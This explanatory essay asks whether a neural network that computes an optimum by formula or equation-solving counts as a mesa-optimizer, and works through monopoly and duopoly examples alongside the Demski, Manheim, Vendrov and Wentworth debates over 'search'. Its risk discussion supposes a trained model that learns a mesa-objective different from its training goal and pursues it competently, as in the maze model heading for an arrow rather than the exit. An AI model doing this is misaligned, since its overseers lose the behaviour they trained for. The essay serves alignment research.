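# Whether analytically computing an optimum counts as mesa-optimization

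## What a mesa-optimizer is and why a model might compute an optimum

A mesa-optimizer is a trained machine learning model that itself performs optimization. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues introduced the term in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) because they were concerned that such a model could emerge from training with a goal nobody gave it. They had in mind a model that searches through possible plans or outputs and keeps those that score well. But many optimization problems can also be solved analytically. For example, to find the largest rectangular field that a fixed length of fence can enclose, someone can try different rectangles, or they can write the area as a function of the width and find the width at which the area stops growing, which gives a square. A trained network could also compute an optimum analytically, and it is not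 obvious whether it would then count as a mesa-optimizer.

### Training as a search, and the definition of an optimizer

A neural network is a large arithmetic procedure whose results depend on its parameters, of which there can be billions. Programmers set these parameters indirectly, by choosing an objective function, a rule that scores every option, and a learning algorithm that adjusts the parameters to improve the score. The usual learning algorithm is gradient descent. At each step it calculates how a slight change in each parameter would affect the score, then shifts them all a little to improve it. Hubinger and colleagues describe this as a search through the space of possible parameters. They call the learning algorithm the base optimizer, and the criterion it uses to select a model the base objective.

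A trained model need not be an optimizer itself. An image classifier makes few errors because training selected it for that, but it generally doesn't optimize anything when it labels a picture. Under the 2019 definition, an optimizer is a system that is "internally searching through a search space" for elements that score high on "some objective function that is explicitly represented within the system". The search space may consist of outputs, policies, plans, strategies or similar things. A mesa-optimizer is a trained model that meets this definition. The prefix *mesa* is meant as the opposite of *meta*, since the model sits one level below the optimizer that trained it. The term refers to the whole network and does not imply a separate agent inside it.

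A mesa-optimizer's mesa-objective is the criterion it uses to choose between outputs. Programmers write only the base objective, and the mesa-objective is whatever criterion produced good results in training.

To meet the definition, a system must therefore search a space of options internally and explicitly represent its objective. A network meets both requirements if it predicts where each of several routes through a maze leads and picks the one that ends at the exit. An analytic solver, which obtains an optimum from equations or formulas without scoring candidate options, does not obviously meet either. It has no list of options to go through, and a finished formula for the width that maximizes a field's area may contain nothing recognizable as the area.

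Hubinger and colleagues write that it would be hard to judge whether a given model is a mesa-optimizer, because there is "no general and precise definition" of an optimizer and because neural networks are so opaque.

### The bottle cap

"Risks from Learned Optimization" classifies a system as an optimizer by the algorithm it runs, not by its effects. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it runs no optimization algorithm. The optimizer is the person who searched through possible designs for one that would hold water.

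The example comes from *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, a short post by the AI safety researcher Filan, who gives much of the credit to his colleague Abram Demski. Filan argues against definitions on which a system optimizes an objective to the extent that the objective reaches much higher values than it would if the system were absent or doing something random. The cap passes that test, but Filan admits that the case is not decisive, because one of the definitions excludes the cap if "rigid object of a certain shape" is a simpler description of it than "optimizer". He therefore gives his liver as a second example. Without it he would die and earn nothing, so it greatly benefits his bank balance, and it is a complicated organ with no simple description. Still, it seems wrong to say that a liver optimizes a bank balance.

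The test also misses some real optimizers. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan borrowed a kind of example from moral philosophy in which a person acts on her own decision, but something else would have brought about the same act if she had decided otherwise. An optimizer with a similar backup is still an optimizer, even though it makes no difference to the outcome. Filan hoped that someone would find a definition that refers to a system's mechanism and avoids these counterexamples. In a later review of his post, he wrote that to his knowledge nobody had.

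Hubinger and colleagues use a separate term, behavioral objective, for the goal an observer would infer from what a system does. Even a bottle cap has one, the trivial objective of behaving like a bottle cap. Two networks that always give the same answers share a behavioral objective, whether they reach those answers by search, by formula or from memory. The 2019 definition of a mesa-optimizer, however, depends on which method a network uses.

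### Hubinger's case for looking inside

In 2021 Hubinger defended this mechanistic approach in an interview with Filan on the podcast AXRP. His main argument is that a model's behaviour in training doesn't establish whether it has an internal objective. One model might optimize for such an objective, while another has none and relies on heuristics that happened to work. The two could give identical outputs on every training example, yet they may generalize to new situations in very different ways.

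The same ambiguity affects what a model aims at. Hubinger imagines a model trained on small mazes with a green arrow at each exit, then given larger mazes with the arrow somewhere in the middle. The model may get lost, find the exit, or competently navigate to the arrow. In training, a model that heads for the arrow would have performed the same as one that heads for the exit.

Hubinger also wanted to estimate how often training produces optimizers. Gradient descent has inductive biases, meaning that it favours some models over others that fit the data equally well, and he thinks it favours simple ones. The estimate therefore depends on what an optimizer looks like inside and how simple that is. He compares a search procedure with a lookup table that gives the same answers. The search is slower to run but takes far less space to describe, so training should favour it if training favours short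 descriptions.

Filan objected that gradient descent selects mostly on behaviour, and that researchers can say very little about what happens inside a network. Hubinger accepted both points. He said he had no idea how often networks at the time were mesa-optimizers when Filan asked, but guessed that most were not.

These arguments give good reason to care about a model's internal structure, but less reason to think that search is the part that matters. Hubinger contrasts search with heuristics or a lookup table, and an analytic solver doesn't fit well in either category. Like a search, it can be right in cases that never came up in training. Where a convenient formula exists, it can also be both short to describe and quick to run.

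### Finding an optimum without trying options

An optimum can sometimes be calculated without comparing options. If a score varies smoothly with a choice, and the best choice is not at the edge of the permitted range, then a small change from the best choice leaves the score the same, to a first approximation. Written as an equation, this is called the first-order condition. Minima can also satisfy it, so its solutions need a further check. *Paradoxes and Problems in the Causal Interpretation of Equilibrium Economics* (Dogra, 2024) uses the standard example of a firm that buys each input up to the point where one more unit would add exactly as much revenue as it costs. An outsider who knows the firm's technology and the prices it faces can work out its purchases from that condition, without comparing purchasing plans.

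The other idea is equilibrium, a state in which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. In a market, this means a price at which sellers want to sell exactly as much as buyers want to buy. *What's A "Market"?* similarly describes market prices as the ratios at which traders are collectively willing to trade once they have equilibrated. Dogra points out that economists once used "equilibrium" for the resting point of a process, but in modern usage an equilibrium assumption describes a relation between people's choices and leaves out how it came about. An equation between supply and demand doesn't specify who sets the price or how they find the right one.

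He adds that the firm's optimality condition and the market's clearing condition can have the same mathematical form, even though the firm chooses its inputs and nobody in the market model chooses the price. This matters for analytic solvers because we cannot tell from the equation alone whether its solution is anyone's optimum.

### Why a text predictor might do this

It may seem odd that a model trained only to predict text should compute optima at all. Part of the answer is a toy calculation by Hubinger and colleagues about where optimization is best done. Let a task come in *N* versions, each of which needs its own policy, and let training have *P* bits of optimization power to spend, where one bit halves the set of remaining candidates. Building a model that does *x* bits of optimizing every time it runs costs *f*(*x*) of this budget, and training must spread the rest over all *N* versions.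 Each version then receives

(*P* − *f*(*x*)) / *N* + *x*

bits in total. As *N* grows, the first term shrinks towards zero, while *x* stays as it is. In a varied enough environment it therefore pays to produce a model that works out its answers on the spot. The paper presents this as a sketch with questionable assumptions. It has search in view, but the sum is the same for a model that solves an equation afresh in each new case.

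Language models learn by assigning probabilities to the next word or word fragment. Yudkowsky (2023) points out in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that much of the text they predict records how things turned out. The results section of a scientific paper or a news story about the day's events describes the outcome of some process in the world, and a model must get that outcome right to predict the words well.

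Suppose a trade paper reports on a morning at a fruit market. At 10 dollars a crate, buyers would have taken 120 crates and growers would have brought 60. For each extra dollar, buyers would have taken 10 fewer crates and growers would have brought 10 more. The report ends with the price at which the market settled, which the model has to predict. At 10 dollars the shortfall is 60 crates, and each extra dollar reduces it by 20, so the price is 13 dollars and 90 crates are sold.

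The price in the report results from many decisions. Each grower weighed what another crate would cost to pick and carry, and each buyer weighed what another crate was worth. Some of them may have searched in the full sense, comparing one plan with another. The predictor can calculate the price in a few steps of arithmetic, without simulating any growers or trying out different prices. Real reports rarely include all the numbers this requires, so a model would usually have to fill in rough estimates from other text it had learned from, but the shortcut would be the same. Economists use it routinely. Weyl (2014) defines price theory as a method that derives a small collection of prices sufficient to characterize problems of allocation in rich economies.

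Hubinger and colleagues thought that predicting people might well be different. They suggested that because humans often act as optimizers, a model that predicts them may have to run something similar to human judgment, and that a system able to reason about optimization could probably reuse that machinery to do its own optimizing. In the interview, Hubinger added that a language model might come up with several continuations and evaluate them, much as a writer looks for the right word. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) also allows that mesa-optimizers can arise in next-word prediction. Yudkowsky has the opposite intuition. He writes that someone who predicts how a flint handaxe will chip is not mostly a process that behaves like a handaxe.

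The market example gives him limited support. It shows that a predictor can sometimes get the result of other people's optimization without repeating it, but not that any network does so. As a reader replied to Yudkowsky, the post argues for a claim about the training task, which leaves open what the trained networks are. Developers also now add other kinds of training after text prediction, which may change what a network computes.

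The shortcut also depends on the market being in equilibrium. Dogra warns that equilibrium models can give absurd results, as when every trader copies the average action of the others and the average matches a fact that none of them observed. *Competitive Markets as Distributed Backprop* describes a market out of equilibrium as an unusual variant of gradient descent, in which local information moves the market generally downhill. A model predicting prices while the market was still adjusting might have to follow that movement step by step, and the equation for the equilibrium would be of limited help.

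### The definition and the risks

*Institutional AI* (2026) characterizes mesa-optimization as models becoming internal optimizers whose objectives diverge from the goals of training. This makes divergence part of the definition, but Hubinger and colleagues also count an internal optimizer as a mesa-optimizer if its objective agrees with the base objective in every environment, and they call it robustly aligned. They explain in a footnote that their ultimate worry is optimization towards a coherent but unsafe objective, and they leave open whether search is necessary or sufficient for that.

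In the interview, Filan questioned whether "mesa-optimizer" was the right category, since a lookup table that reproduced everything a dangerous mesa-optimizer does would not be a mesa-optimizer but would presumably be just as big a problem. Hubinger replied that training is very unlikely to find such a table, because it would have to store the results of complex optimization for every situation, including ones outside the training data. That reply is reasonable for tables, but it doesn't apply to an analytic solver, which has to store only an equation or a method for solving one.

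A model that reaches an optimum by solving an equation or applying a formula may or may not satisfy the 2019 definition, depending on what counts as searching and what counts as representing an objective. Whether it carries the same risks as a mesa-optimizer is a separate question that needs its own evidence. One risk is that the model has learned the wrong goal and pursues it competently. The other is that a change to one input or component could turn its abilities to a different goal. A model could carry either risk without meeting the definition, and a model that meets the definition could have an objective that matches the base objective everywhere.

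## Five ways of arriving at the same optimum

A standard problem from introductory economics is simple enough to solve in five quite different ways, all of which can give the same answer. One firm is the only seller of a product and has to decide how many units to make. The more it makes, the lower the price at which it can sell them all. If it makes *q* units, the price is *a* − *bq*, where *a* is the price at which nobody buys and *b* is the amount by which each extra unit lowers the price. Each unit costs *c* to make, so the firm's profit is

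(*a* − *bq* − *c*)*q*.

If *a* is 100, *b* is 1 and *c* is 20, the best quantity is 40. The firm sells at a price of 60, earns 40 on each unit and makes a profit of 1,600.

In the lecture slides *Monopoly and Duopoly*, Sgroi proves a slightly more general result without calculus by rewriting the profit so that *q* appears only inside a square. With the numbers above, the profit becomes 1,600 − (*q* − 40)². A square is never negative, so no quantity can earn more than 1,600, and only 40 earns that much. The formula also shows that the profit lost by choosing another quantity is the square of the error, so a firm that misses the best quantity by 5 units loses 25.

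### One seller, five procedures

The simplest procedure is to look up a stored answer. A system that has encountered this exact market before retrieves the number 40. It needs no information about prices or costs, as long as it recognizes the case. But it has no answer for a case it hasn't stored, and if *a*, *b* and *c* could each take 100 values, a complete table would need a million entries.

A fixed formula replaces the table with one expression, (*a* − *c*)/(2*b*), which here is 80 divided by 2, or 40. The system subtracts, doubles and divides, but it never calculates a profit. A person or some earlier process has already solved the general problem, so the system only has to put in the numbers. The formula is correct for every market of this kind in which *a* is greater than *c*.

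Derive-and-solve starts one stage earlier, with the profit function as its input. It differentiates the function to get *a* − 2*bq* − *c*, sets this to zero and solves for *q*. With the numbers filled in, the first-order condition is 80 − 2*q* = 0, so *q* = 40. If the system never fills in the numbers, its result is the fixed formula.

The same steps work on functions to which the seller's formula doesn't apply. Osborne, in *Mathematical methods for economic theory*, gives the example of a firm that turns *x* units of input into √*x* units of output. It pays *w* per unit of input and receives *p* per unit of output, so its profit is *p*√*x* − *wx*. Setting the derivative to zero and solving for *x* gives *x* = (*p*/2*w*)². Derive-and-solve needs an equation with a closed-form solution, meaning an expression that gives the answer in a fixed, finite number of permitted operations. Many equations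 have no such solution.

An iterative solver starts from a trial quantity and improves it step by step, for example with gradient steps, which move the quantity in proportion to the slope of the profit. At a quantity of zero the slope is 80, so with a step size of 0.1 the solver moves to 8. The slope there is 64, so the next step takes it to 14.4, and the one after that to 19.52. Each step covers a fifth of the remaining distance to 40, so the solver is at about 39.5 after 20 steps and keeps getting closer to 40 without reaching it. A step size of 0.5 would land on 40 immediately, while anything above 1 would overshoot by more each time.

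Newton's method uses the curvature, which is the rate at which the slope changes, to calculate how far to move. The seller's slope falls by 2 with each extra unit. At a quantity of zero, the slope is 80, so it reaches zero after 40 units, and the method moves straight to 40. At a quantity of 100, the slope is −120, so the method moves back 60 units, again to 40.

TTIC's *Newton method and Hessian Geometry* (2026), notes for a course on convex optimization, proves this for quadratic functions in any number of variables. If the function curves upwards in every direction, one full Newton step from any starting point lands exactly on its minimum. The result applies to the seller's problem if we minimize the negative of profit. The notes also apply it to ridge regression, which fits a linear rule to data while penalizing large coefficients. One Newton step gives the exact best fit, whereas gradient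 descent approaches it gradually. However, each Newton step takes more computation, because with *n* variables it requires solving *n* simultaneous linear equations, which takes on the order of *n*³ operations by direct methods.

The one-step result makes it hard to distinguish sharply between an iterative solver and an analytic one. Each Newton step replaces the function with a quadratic approximation and minimizes that quadratic in closed form, by setting its gradient to zero (Farina 2025, *Hessians, preconditioning, and Newton's method*). The seller's profit is already quadratic, so the approximation is exact. From any quantity *q*, the step leads to *q* + (80 − 2*q*)/2, and the starting point cancels out. The remaining algebra is the same as in derive-and-solve.

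With other functions, Newton's method has to repeat the step, and it can diverge. Farina tries it on log(*e*^(2*x*) + *e*^(−2*x*)), which is smallest at zero. From a starting point of 0.5, the method comes within 0.0001 of the minimum in four steps. From 0.7, it jumps to −1.35, then to 26.1, then to −2.79 × 10⁴⁴. Gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 gets from 0.7 to about 0.02 in eight steps. Away from its minimum, the function is almost straight, so a quadratic fitted there approximates the rest of the curve poorly. TTIC describes a common remedy: keep the direction of the Newton step but shorten it until the function has fallen far enough. A solver that does this has to score its trial points, unlike the plain method.

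The fifth procedure, enumerate-and-score, lists some quantities, calculates the profit for each and keeps the best. Quantities of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 give profits of 700, 1,200, 1,500, 1,600 and 1,500, so it picks 40. It finds the optimum only because 40 is on the list. If the quantities had gone up in fifteens, it would have picked 45 and earned 1,575. It doesn't need a derivative or a smooth curve, only a way to score each option, which could be a simulation that nobody can write down as an equation. Its main drawback is that the number of options grows quickly. One product with five possible quantities has only five options, but ten such products have almost ten million combinations.

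### Two sellers and an equilibrium

Suppose a second firm with the same costs enters the market. The price depends on the total quantity, so the first firm's profit is (80 − *q*₁ − *q*₂)*q*₁, and its best quantity depends on what the other firm does. Setting the derivative with respect to *q*₁ to zero gives *q*₁ = 40 − *q*₂/2, called the firm's best response. In equilibrium, each firm's quantity is the best response to the other's. INOMICS's *Economics Terms A-Z* finds the equilibrium by substituting one best response into the other, which gives (*a* − *c*)/(3*b*) for each firm, or 26.67 units here. The single seller's formula is the same except that it has a 2 in place of the 3.

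A stored answer and a fixed formula work here as before. Derive-and-solve now differentiates each firm's profit function with respect to that firm's own quantity and solves the two equations together. An iterative solver can have the firms take turns responding to each other. If the second firm starts by producing nothing, the first responds with 40, the second with 20, the first with 30 and the second with 25. The responses alternate above and below 26.67, each half as far from it as the one before.

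According to lecture slides from the University of Pisa, any point where such a sequence settles is an equilibrium, although in some games it never settles. Cournot, who published the two-seller model in 1838, thought of his equilibrium as such a resting point. In a passage quoted in *Cournot competition*, he argues that a producer who leaves it temporarily "will be brought back to it".

Enumeration needs a bigger change, because no single score ranks the pairs of quantities. The system has to check, for each pair, whether either firm could earn more by changing its own quantity alone. Suppose both firms make 20 units and earn 800 each. Either could earn 900 by switching to 30 while the other stays at 20, so the pair fails the test. The pair that passes is 26.67 each, even though each firm then earns only 711.

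The equilibrium is therefore worse for the two firms together than making 20 units each. Their joint profit is 1,422, which is eight-ninths of the 1,600 they could have shared, and *Cournot Industry Performance* gives the same fraction for two firms with linear demand and constant unit costs. The equilibrium doesn't maximize total welfare either, which economists measure by adding profits to the buyers' surplus, the difference between what the units are worth to buyers and what they pay. Sgroi shows that total welfare is highest where the price equals the cost of one more unit, which in this market means a price of 20 and a total of 80 units.

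| Outcome | Total quantity | Price | Joint profit | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest joint profit | 40 | 60 | 1,600 | 2,400 |
| Equilibrium | 53.33 | 46.67 | 1,422 | 2,844 |
| Highest total welfare | 80 | 20 | 0 | 3,200 |

If either firm could set both quantities, it would take the whole market for itself rather than choose the equilibrium. A system that evaluates (*a* − *c*)/(3*b*) therefore computes a result that follows from both firms' objectives but is not the best overall outcome for either.

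It may still be the maximum of something. Slade (1994), in *What Does an Oligopoly Maximize?*, asks whether a few competing firms might behave as if a single agent were maximizing a "fictitious" objective, and derives the conditions under which this is so. In the present example, such an objective exists:

80(*q*₁ + *q*₂) − *q*₁² − *q*₂² − *q*₁*q*₂.

If one firm changes its quantity while the other's stays fixed, this expression changes by exactly as much as the first firm's profit. Game theorists call such a function an exact potential, which Monderer and Shapley defined in 1996. It reaches its maximum when both firms make 26.67 units. It differs from joint profit only in subtracting *q*₁*q*₂ once instead of twice, and neither firm has any reason to maximize it. An optimizer that maximized this function would give the same quantities as the equilibrium formula.

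### When a zero derivative is not enough

The analytic procedures rely on the derivative being zero at the best choice. Osborne calls a point with a zero derivative a stationary point and shows that being stationary is neither necessary nor sufficient for being a maximum.

Suppose the score is *q*³ − 3*q* and *q* can't be negative. The derivative is 3*q*² − 3, which is zero when *q* is 1. But the score at that point is −2, the lowest possible, so a system that solved the equation and stopped would return the worst choice. Newton's method can also end up at this point, because it finds where the slope is zero, whether or not the score is high there. From a starting point of 2 it goes to 1.25, then to 1.025, and closes in on 1. Uphill gradient steps would move away from 1. The usual safeguard is to check the second derivative, which here is 6*q*. At 1 it is positive, so the curve bends upwards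 and the point is a minimum. Osborne sets an exercise with essentially the same curve upside down, where the point at 1 is a local maximum.

The problem can also arise for a firm. At the end of his input example, Osborne asks what happens if *x* units of input yield *x*² units of output instead of √*x*. The profit is then *px*² − *wx*, and its only stationary point is *w*/(2*p*), where the firm makes its largest loss. No quantity is best, because beyond that point profit rises without limit as the firm buys more input.

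A limit on the permitted choices causes a different failure. Suppose the single seller's factory can make at most 30 units. At 30 the derivative is 80 − 60, or 20, so profit is still rising when the firm reaches its limit. The firm does best by making 30 units and earning 1,500, although the derivative isn't zero anywhere in the permitted range. The fixed formula still gives 40, which the factory can't make. The formula can also fail at the bottom of the range. If each unit cost 120, it would give −10, but the firm should make nothing.

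Iowa State University's *Single Variable Optimization* also lists points where the derivative doesn't exist as possible maxima. The seller would face such a point if its first 30 units cost 20 each to make and overtime pay raised the cost of each additional unit to 50. Just below 30 units, profit would rise by 20 per unit, and just above, it would fall by 10 per unit. The best quantity would be 30, but setting the derivative of profit to zero wouldn't find it.

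To maximize a smooth function on an interval, provided that it has a maximum, Osborne finds the stationary points in the interval, computes the score at each of them and at the endpoints, and chooses the highest. For the factory with a limit of 30 units, the only candidates are zero and 30, with profits of 0 and 1,500. Derive-and-solve therefore still ends by comparing options, although calculus has reduced them to two.

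With several variables, the list can be much harder to make because the boundary may contain infinitely many points. Osborne works through a function of two variables on a rectangle, where each edge is a separate maximization problem. The stationary point in the middle has the lowest score, and the four corners tie for the highest. He warns that finding the highest score on the boundary is difficult for many problems.

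Sometimes a proof makes the comparison unnecessary. The second derivative of the seller's profit is −2 at every quantity, so the curve bends downwards everywhere. Osborne proves that any stationary point of such a function is its overall maximum. Anyone who already knows that the seller's profit has this shape can skip the second-derivative check. A formula can also have the limits built in. With a capacity of 30, the answer is the smaller of 30 and (*a* − *c*)/(2*b*), or zero if that expression is negative. Sgroi writes the two sellers' best responses similarly, as the larger of zero and an expression. Evaluating such a formula involves comparing quantities, but not calculating any profit.

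The table sets out what each procedure needs in the single seller's problem.

| Procedure | What it stores | What it takes as input | What it evaluates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored answer | The number 40, filed under this market | Something that identifies the market | Nothing beyond the match |
| Fixed formula | The expression (*a* − *c*)/(2*b*), perhaps with limits built in | The values of *a*, *b* and *c* | The expression, once |
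| Derive-and-solve | Rules for differentiating functions and solving equations | The profit function and any limits on *q* | The solution of the first-order condition, and the profit at a few candidates if it has to check them |
| Iterative solver | A rule for updating a trial quantity | The profit function or its derivatives, and a starting quantity | The slope at each trial quantity, the curvature too in Newton's method, and the profit if it tests its steps |
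| Enumerate-and-score | A way to list quantities and keep the best | The profit function, or any other source of scores, and a range of quantities | The profit at every quantity on the list |

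## Whether solving an equation is a search

A system that sets a derivative to zero and solves for the best quantity doesn't seem to be searching, because searching a space means generating options from it and evaluating them. An analytic solver generates only one option, its answer, and doesn't evaluate it. A trained model that works this way therefore fails the first requirement of the 2019 definition, regardless of what it represents.

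The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. The premise about the solver is nearly right, but a solver that has to check the ends of a range compares a few profits before it answers. Most of the disagreement is about what "search" means, because the 2019 definition uses the word without defining it.

### Selection and control

*Selection vs Control* (2019), which Abram Demski wrote in response to the work on mesa-optimizers, provides the best support for excluding analytic solvers. Demski argues that people use "optimizer" for two kinds of process, selection and control. His typical example of selection is simulated annealing, an algorithm that constructs a possible solution, evaluates it and tries again. A selection process can construct any option in its space and gets direct feedback on each one. Evaluating one option doesn't change how good the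 others are, and only the final output matters. His example of control is a heat-seeking missile, which follows only one path. Every movement affects what it can do next, and the target it hits is small only compared with all the other places it could have ended up.

Demski reads the 2019 definition as covering selection but not control, a choice he says "isn't obviously right". He agrees that nobody needs to worry about bottle caps, but the definition also excludes much more powerful things, such as plants, which achieve complicated goals in complicated environments without any apparent representation of a target. A chess program qualifies because it chooses each move by considering many possible moves, even though playing a whole game well is a control problem.

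Demski places the guided missile between the plant and the chess program, and it is the closest of his examples to an analytic solver. It can track its target with a simple model of the world, and he thinks it probably plans with explicit formulae, though he isn't sure about actual missiles. If so, it isn't a selection process and has no "goal" in the mesa-optimizer sense, even though it has a world model and reasons explicitly about how to achieve an objective represented in that model.

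For example, suppose a missile flies at 500 metres per second, and its target is 3,000 metres to the north and flying east at 300 metres per second. To meet the target, the missile has to move east as fast as the target. That leaves √(500² − 300²), or 400 metres per second, for moving north, so it reaches the target after 7.5 seconds. The guidance computer gets the heading from this calculation without evaluating any heading that would miss.

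It is less clear that an analytic solver belongs with control. Demski describes an extreme case in which evaluating an option would take infinite resources. The system then has to output a single option and try to make it good, perhaps using information about the objective, such as its source code. Derive-and-solve does something similar with a profit function, although it could quickly calculate the profit at any quantity. As in selection, its intermediate steps have no consequences outside the calculation, and only the answer matters. An analytic solver therefore lacks the part of selection that the 2019 definition seems to require, but it isn't a typical controller either.

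Demski suggests that selection and control may be two ways of analysing a system rather than two kinds of system. He doesn't claim to have found the one true distinction, and he ends by saying he is probably still somewhat confused about the issue.

### Direct solution as a third category

In *What does Optimization Mean, Again?* (2019), David Manheim puts analytic solving in a separate category called direct solution, which he describes as an extreme case to add to selection and control. His example is an early stage of rocket design, when engineers use mathematical models simple enough to solve for the optimum from the way the problem is set up, without looking over the search space. Later they simulate many designs, which is selection. Manheim counts gradient descent as selection in almost all its uses, although he thinks it is a bit closer to control because it moves through the space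 from one point to the next.

A commenter on the proposal asked whether the distinction was a property of the function or of the algorithm. The commenter also asked whether it mattered that the function had a single global optimum, that a closed-form solution existed, or that someone could prove an answer was optimal. The commenter would have kept direct solution under selection rather than create a new category.

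In the single seller's problem, all five procedures work on the same profit function, but only some of them try out quantities, so the difference must be in the algorithm. A system can calculate the profit for every quantity on a list even though the function has a single optimum and a closed-form solution. The function determines whether a direct solution is available, but under the 2019 definition, what matters is whether the system uses it. Solving the problem directly also doesn't seem to be selection as Demski describes it, since selection involves constructing options and getting feedback on them.

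In the fourth post of the series, Manheim extends his "direct" category to Monte Carlo tree search, in which a game-playing program plays out many possible continuations from the current position. He reasons that this part of the program only plays scenarios forward, while a separate part evaluates the positions. But a tree search generates many options, so "direct" in this sense no longer refers only to systems that generate none.

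Manheim and Demski also disagree about rockets. Manheim thinks the control system that keeps a rocket near its planned path is clearly a mesa-optimizer relative to the design process that produced it, and he says it would use simplified physics. Demski thinks a missile guided by formulae falls outside the definition. The two machines are much alike, and neither author disputes how they work. They disagree because Demski applies the requirement of an internal search more strictly than Manheim does.

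### Search defined by what it achieves

In 2022 the AI alignment writers Ivan Vendrov and John Wentworth argued about the meaning of "search" in the comments on Vendrov's post *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search*. Vendrov uses the word for a process that evaluates a number of candidates and returns the best one, and he counts a process as more search-like the more candidates it considers. His post challenges the idea that training favours search because a search takes little space to describe. Short programs can be very slow. Vendrov's extreme example is bogosort, which shuffles a list at random until it is in order and is probably the shortest sorting program there is. A neural network has a fixed amount of computation for each answer, so any computation it uses to try options is unavailable for a better way of computing the answer directly.

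Wentworth replied that he meant something else by "search". He defines a general search process as one that takes in a problem or objective from a broad class and returns a plan that solves the problem or scores well on the objective. Enumerating actions and evaluating their consequences is one way to do this, but it is very inefficient. Gradient descent improves on it by using slopes. People working on hard problems mostly think about subproblems, abstractions and analogies rather than particular solutions.

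Vendrov agreed about how people think but concluded that their thinking isn't very search-like, since they evaluate perhaps a few dozen possibilities. He put Gauss-Jordan elimination, a method for solving simultaneous linear equations, at the least search-like end of the scale, since it computes the best solution without evaluating any possibilities. He thought it "quite strange" to call that a search algorithm, yet Wentworth's definition would include it. Wentworth didn't deny this, and said he uses "search" and a narrow sense of "optimization" as approximate synonyms.

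Another commenter objected that the definition seemed to cover lookup tables and every other way of solving a problem. Wentworth answered that it excludes methods that work only for a small number of problems. If so, the answer may differ between analytic solvers. The formula (*a* − *c*)/(2*b*) works for one kind of market, so using it isn't a search. Derive-and-solve accepts any function that it can differentiate and solve, so it is a search if that range of functions is wide enough. Wentworth doesn't say how wide it has to be. A system that could handle only quadratic functions would be hard to classify, because its problems would vary enormously but all be of the same type. A quadratic in 100 variables, for example, has 5,150 coefficients besides its constant term.

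Wentworth defends his usage partly by saying that AI researchers have always used "search" in this way, though he gives no evidence for this in the exchange. His stronger reason is that the arguments for expecting mesa-optimizers depend on general problem solving, not on enumeration. For example, Hubinger's argument that training favours short descriptions applies to a method for deriving and solving equations as much as to a search, so it also gives a reason to expect analytic solvers.

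Wentworth's definition would accept any method that was general enough, but the 2019 definition describes a process, so a method that meets Wentworth's may not meet it. On the more natural reading of the 2019 wording, a system that solves for its answer without considering alternatives is not searching.

Vendrov's usage isn't entirely consistent, though. When a commenter suggested that he meant literally going through solutions, Vendrov answered that he meant something that "behaves (especially off the training distribution) as if it’s iterating over solutions". A solver that finds the right quantity in every new market behaves exactly as if it had tried every quantity, so this version would count Gauss-Jordan elimination as search after all. It also conflicts with the 2019 definition, which isn't based on behaviour.

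### Whether a first-order condition works like a constraint

Another argument for including analytic solvers is that efficient planning, as Wentworth points out, rules out large parts of the space of plans at once. Someone who has to buy groceries might first find a free slot in their calendar, then choose whichever shop is closest to where they will be at that time. Finding the slot excludes a huge number of possible trips without the person considering any of them individually. Wentworth also describes relaxation, which means solving an easier problem that ignores most of the constraints, then bringing those constraints back.

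A first-order condition seems to work in much the same way. The seller would earn more by making slightly more at any quantity below 40, and by making slightly less at any quantity above 40, so every quantity except 40 can be ruled out without calculating the profit at any of them. The factory that can make only 30 units also fits the description of relaxation, since a solver can ignore the limit to get 40 and then apply it to get 30.

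However, the constraints Wentworth has in mind mostly come from the environment. A full calendar restricts shopping, meetings and holidays, so planning around it is useful for many goals. A first-order condition comes from the objective, so it changes when the objective does. The shopper also has to choose among several possible times and shops, while the seller's condition leaves nothing to choose.

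*Searching for Search* (2022), a post written at the AI company Conjecture, suggests that a system could search through the constraints themselves. In chess, it might search for threats that any successful plan has to deal with. Its candidates would then be threats rather than moves, so a researcher who looked inside the system for candidate moves could miss the search.

An analytic solver might do something like a search when the algebra is hard. Differentiation follows fixed rules, but solving the resulting equation can take trial and error. A student may try one substitution, see that the equation has become no simpler, and try another. The student is generating and evaluating options, but the options are ways of rewriting an equation, and the test is how simple the result is. If this search made a system a mesa-optimizer, its mesa-objective would be simple equations rather than high profits.

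Ruling out options can't be sufficient for search. *Searching for Search* describes an image classifier, which starts from a huge range of possible images and narrows it down, layer by layer, to a single label. Few people would call this the kind of optimization that makes mesa-optimizers worrying. If we measure optimization in bits, as the post also suggests, a formula that gives the best of 1,024 quantities achieves the same ten bits as a program that scores all 1,024, so counting bits doesn't show which of them searches.

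A supporter of the constraint argument could say that the solver counts as searching and the classifier doesn't because the solver uses an objective to determine what it rules out. But representing an objective is the other requirement of the 2019 definition, so the argument could no longer show that solving is a search without first showing that the solver meets that requirement.

### Cases that divide the two readings

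The table compares the verdicts under two readings of "search". Under Vendrov's original, narrow reading, a system searches if it generates options and evaluates them. Under Wentworth's broad reading, it searches if it can take any goal from a wide class and return an option that scores well.

| Case | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed formula | Not a search | Not a search, because it serves one kind of problem |
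| Derive-and-solve | Not a search, apart from any final comparison of candidates | A search, if it handles a wide enough class of objectives |
| Newton's method on a quadratic | Hardly a search, because it examines only its starting point | A search, because the same method accepts many other functions |
| Gaussian elimination | Not a search | Part of a search, if another step turns objectives into equations |
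| Square root by iteration inside a formula | Not a search for the optimum | Not a search for the optimum |
| A* | A search | A search, because it accepts any start and destination |
| Branch-and-bound | A search, as long as it still has to try options | A search |

Newton's method reaches the seller's optimum, 40, in a single step. It uses the slope and curvature at the starting point, but doesn't calculate the profit there or at 40. Plain gradient descent also needs only slopes, and both Vendrov and Wentworth treat it as a clear case of search. If measuring a slope counts as evaluation, a single Newton step evaluates only the starting point, not the 40 it returns. A strict reader might say that it evaluates nothing, because it never calculates a profit.

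On a function that isn't quadratic, the same program may have to visit many points. On the narrow reading, this makes it more search-like even though its code hasn't changed. Vendrov accepts that search comes in degrees. He wouldn't call five steps of gradient descent over a billion parameters very search-like, because the steps contribute so little compared with whatever set up the starting point and the error signal. On the broad reading, the classification is more stable because it depends on the range of functions the program can handle rather than the one it receives.

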